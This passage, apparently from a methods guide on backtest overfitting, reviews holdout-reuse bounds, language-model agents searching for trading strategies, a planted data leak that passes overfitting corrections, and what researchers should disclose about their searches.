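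The Ladder would withhold most real improvements. If it started from the historical mean and required an improvement of one standard error over 240 months, a feature with a true R² of 0.5% would pass about 30% of the time, compared with 11% for a useless one. Halving the Ladder's guaranteed maximum error takes about eight times as many observations. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data required also grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Everyone who studies the S&P 500 uses the same history, so the number of "accounts" is large and unknown.

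Both guarantees assume independent observations and a score with fixed limits, but volatile months tend to follow each other and squared forecast errors have no upper limit. More importantly, the methods work only if researchers have no other access to the test data, but anyone can download past market returns, and most researchers already know what happened in 2008.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that k yes-or-no answers from the test set can raise the false-positive rate of a later test by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. This holds for any data distribution, provided the later test would be valid for a model chosen in advance. An investment firm could have one employee hold back new returns and answer questions about them with only "yes" or "no". After five answers, the final p-value would have to be below 0.05/32, or about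 0.0016, to keep the false-positive rate at 5%. After ten, it would have to be below about 0.00005, so this method allows very few questions.

### Trading strategies from language-model agents

A language-model agent can run an adaptive search without human supervision, proposing a trading strategy, receiving the backtest results, and using them to propose the next one. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay built a system that records every backtest in such a search, so nobody has to remember how many trials were run. The agents never received scores from the held-out period.

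| Search | Strategies in the record | Best Sharpe ratio during the search | Same strategy on held-out data | Probability of backtest overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, 453 US stocks | 102 | 1.69 | 0.18 | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 453 US stocks | about 80 | 0.44 | −0.33 | 51% |
| GPT-4.1, 39 exchange-traded funds | 20 | 0.37 | −0.23 | 80% |

The best strategy in the first row bought stocks that had recently fallen, taking trading volume into account. Its Sharpe ratio of 1.69 beat the 1.15 from holding all the stocks equally. It also exceeded 1.21, the highest Sharpe ratio expected by luck from 102 trials, but its deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86, below the usual threshold of 0.95. Over the next four years the strategy returned 4.7% in total, compared with 40.8% for holding the stocks. The probability of backtest overfitting was nevertheless only 1%, because the strategy kept its rank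 among candidates that mostly lost money.

No strategy that the agents discovered passed the study's tests, but this is limited evidence against the strategies because a Sharpe ratio measured over four years has a standard error of about 0.5. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 would usually fail. In five shorter searches, the agents' strategies had held-out Sharpe ratios between 0.59 and 0.70, but they failed the correction for the number of trials and did little better than holding the stocks, which had a ratio of 0.60.

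### A feature that contains tomorrow's return

Gençay also planted a strategy that used the next day's return as a feature. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the search period and 51.5 in the held-out period, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00. According to the abstract of *What survives honest evaluation?*, the strategy also passed the test based on the probability of backtest overfitting.

Corrections for the size of a search account for lucky results. They don't detect leaked data, so passing them is no evidence that the data are free of leaks.

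Nobody would believe a Sharpe ratio of 35, so this leak is easy to spot. A smaller leak that raises the ratio from 0.5 to 1.5 would be more dangerous, because the result would look like a good strategy. Gençay's system keeps such features out by letting the agents choose only from an approved list, which works only if the list is correct. Nikolopoulos's audit on artificial returns, which caught a leak of the same kind, is a useful second check.

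### Applying the correction during the search

In a later paper, Gençay applied the correction during the search. After every trial, the program uses the number of trials so far and the spread of their Sharpe ratios to recalculate a threshold meant to screen out lucky results. It accepts a strategy only if the strategy's score exceeds both the previous best score and this threshold. When the search ends, it checks the strategy again against the final threshold.

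Of the 37 searches with this correction, 36 reported no discovery, while all 16 searches without it reported a strategy. The researchers fixed their rules before any of these runs. In every search, with or without the correction, the 95% interval for the selected strategy's held-out Sharpe ratio included zero. The one strategy that passed the correction had a held-out ratio of 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

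The contrast between 36 of 37 and 16 of 16 results partly from the design, because the uncorrected program always reports its best candidate. The correction changed the program's conclusions, but there is no sign that it helped the program find better strategies. Gençay acknowledges that the experiment contained no strategy with a known real advantage, so nobody can tell how often the correction would reject a good one. The models were GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which are no longer the strongest available, and a better model might search differently.

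If the bar a score must clear is computed from the search's own trials, adding near-copies of average candidates lowers it. The copies shrink the spread of scores faster than they raise K(N), which grows with the number of trials N. Such a bar therefore needs a fixed floor or a rule that it never falls.

In the GPT-4.1 searches on US stocks, more than 60% of candidates were near-copies of an earlier candidate, with returns correlated at 0.95 or higher. The earlier figure of six to eight independent trials per hundred comes from one measure, and a second, based on the average correlation, gave 10 to 32. Because the result depends on the measure, a researcher should report the actual number of trials and give any effective number only as additional information.

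Three searches in the paper used feedback modelled on the Ladder, so the language model was told only whether a candidate had improved on the best score by at least 0.10. None led to a reported discovery, but three searches are too few to show whether the coarser feedback reduced overfitting.

Both papers use 2022–2025 as the held-out period for US stocks. The programs never chose strategies by their scores in those years, so the reuse probably did little harm. But when Gençay designed the second study, he already knew how the first set of strategies had performed in that period, so it was no longer fully held out.

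### Showing the other 832 candidates

In *VST*, Li, Liu and Liu (2026) report every candidate portfolio, not only the ones they selected. Their language-model agents produced 852 stock portfolios from the CSI 1000, an index of smaller Chinese companies. The researchers ranked the portfolios by Sharpe ratio in a development period and measured them again in a later period that the agents had never used.

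| Portfolios | Median Sharpe ratio in the later period | Share with a positive ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Best 5 in development | 0.26 | 80% |
| Best 10 in development | 0.48 | 80% |
| Best 20 in development | 0.71 | 80% |
| All 852 | −0.23 | 42% |

As the last row shows, most of the agents' 852 portfolios lost money, and the result depends on being able to pick good ones in advance. The ranking helped only a little, with a correlation of 0.19 between the portfolios' ranks in the two periods. The best portfolio in development had a later Sharpe ratio of just 0.25.

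The top 20 portfolios had Sharpe ratios of 1.50 to 1.98 in development, all above the luck bar of 1.36 for 852 independent trials. Their median fell to 0.71 in the later period. The researchers didn't use that period to rank the portfolios, but the abstract features the group of 20, which did best of the three group sizes. If they chose that group after seeing these results, the 0.71 is somewhat too high. It also excludes trading costs, which can be large for small companies, and comes from a single run of the system.

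### What to disclose

A reader needs enough information to work out how much freedom the search had. The report should include:

- the number of trials, including failed ones, and what counted as a trial;
- the score of every trial, or at least the median and spread, next to the winner's score;
- how each new candidate depended on earlier scores, and how the researcher chose the winner;
- every occasion on which a person or program saw test data, and what they saw;
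- where the candidate features came from, and which years their original authors had used;
- the rule for stopping the search, and whether the researcher set it in advance.

The stopping rule affects the chance of a false discovery even if the number of trials is counted correctly. Suppose a researcher tests independent useless models one at a time, applies a Bonferroni correction for the number tried so far, and stops at the first significant result. Within 100 trials, she has a 23% chance of a false discovery instead of 5%. If she had set a maximum of 100 trials in advance and corrected every test for all 100, the chance would be at most 5%. Gençay saw a similar effect in three searches with an adjustable budget. In each search, a strategy passed an earlier check but failed the final one, after more trials had made the threshold stricter.

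In the running example, the researcher could make a full disclosure in a few sentences. She would state that she fitted all 1,023 subsets of ten published features on 480 months, scored each subset on the next 240, stopped at the end of the list, and reported the highest R². She would give the median score beside it and attach the full table. If she had used the 11-trial shortcut instead, she would also need to describe the rule, because readers could not tell from the number 11 that there were 1,024 possible outcomes.

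Dehkordi and colleagues show how to keep such a record in a larger project. They logged every variant and every access to the test data in files that allow additions but no deletions. They also fixed the analysis plan with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the document, and released the test results only once. Their model's signal had an information coefficient of 0.065 in the last validation quarter but only 0.020 in the test. Some trading rules they had found in the validation data, with Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8, also failed in the test.

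With language models, the data seen also include the model's training text. All the models in that study came out after the test period ended, so their training text may have covered events in that period. The researchers removed company names from the news, but the commercial models could still pick the right company from four candidates in 62% to 74% of cases, compared with a baseline of 28%. Because a record of trials can't show what was in a model's training text, the researchers have also registered a further test on news published after the models' release.
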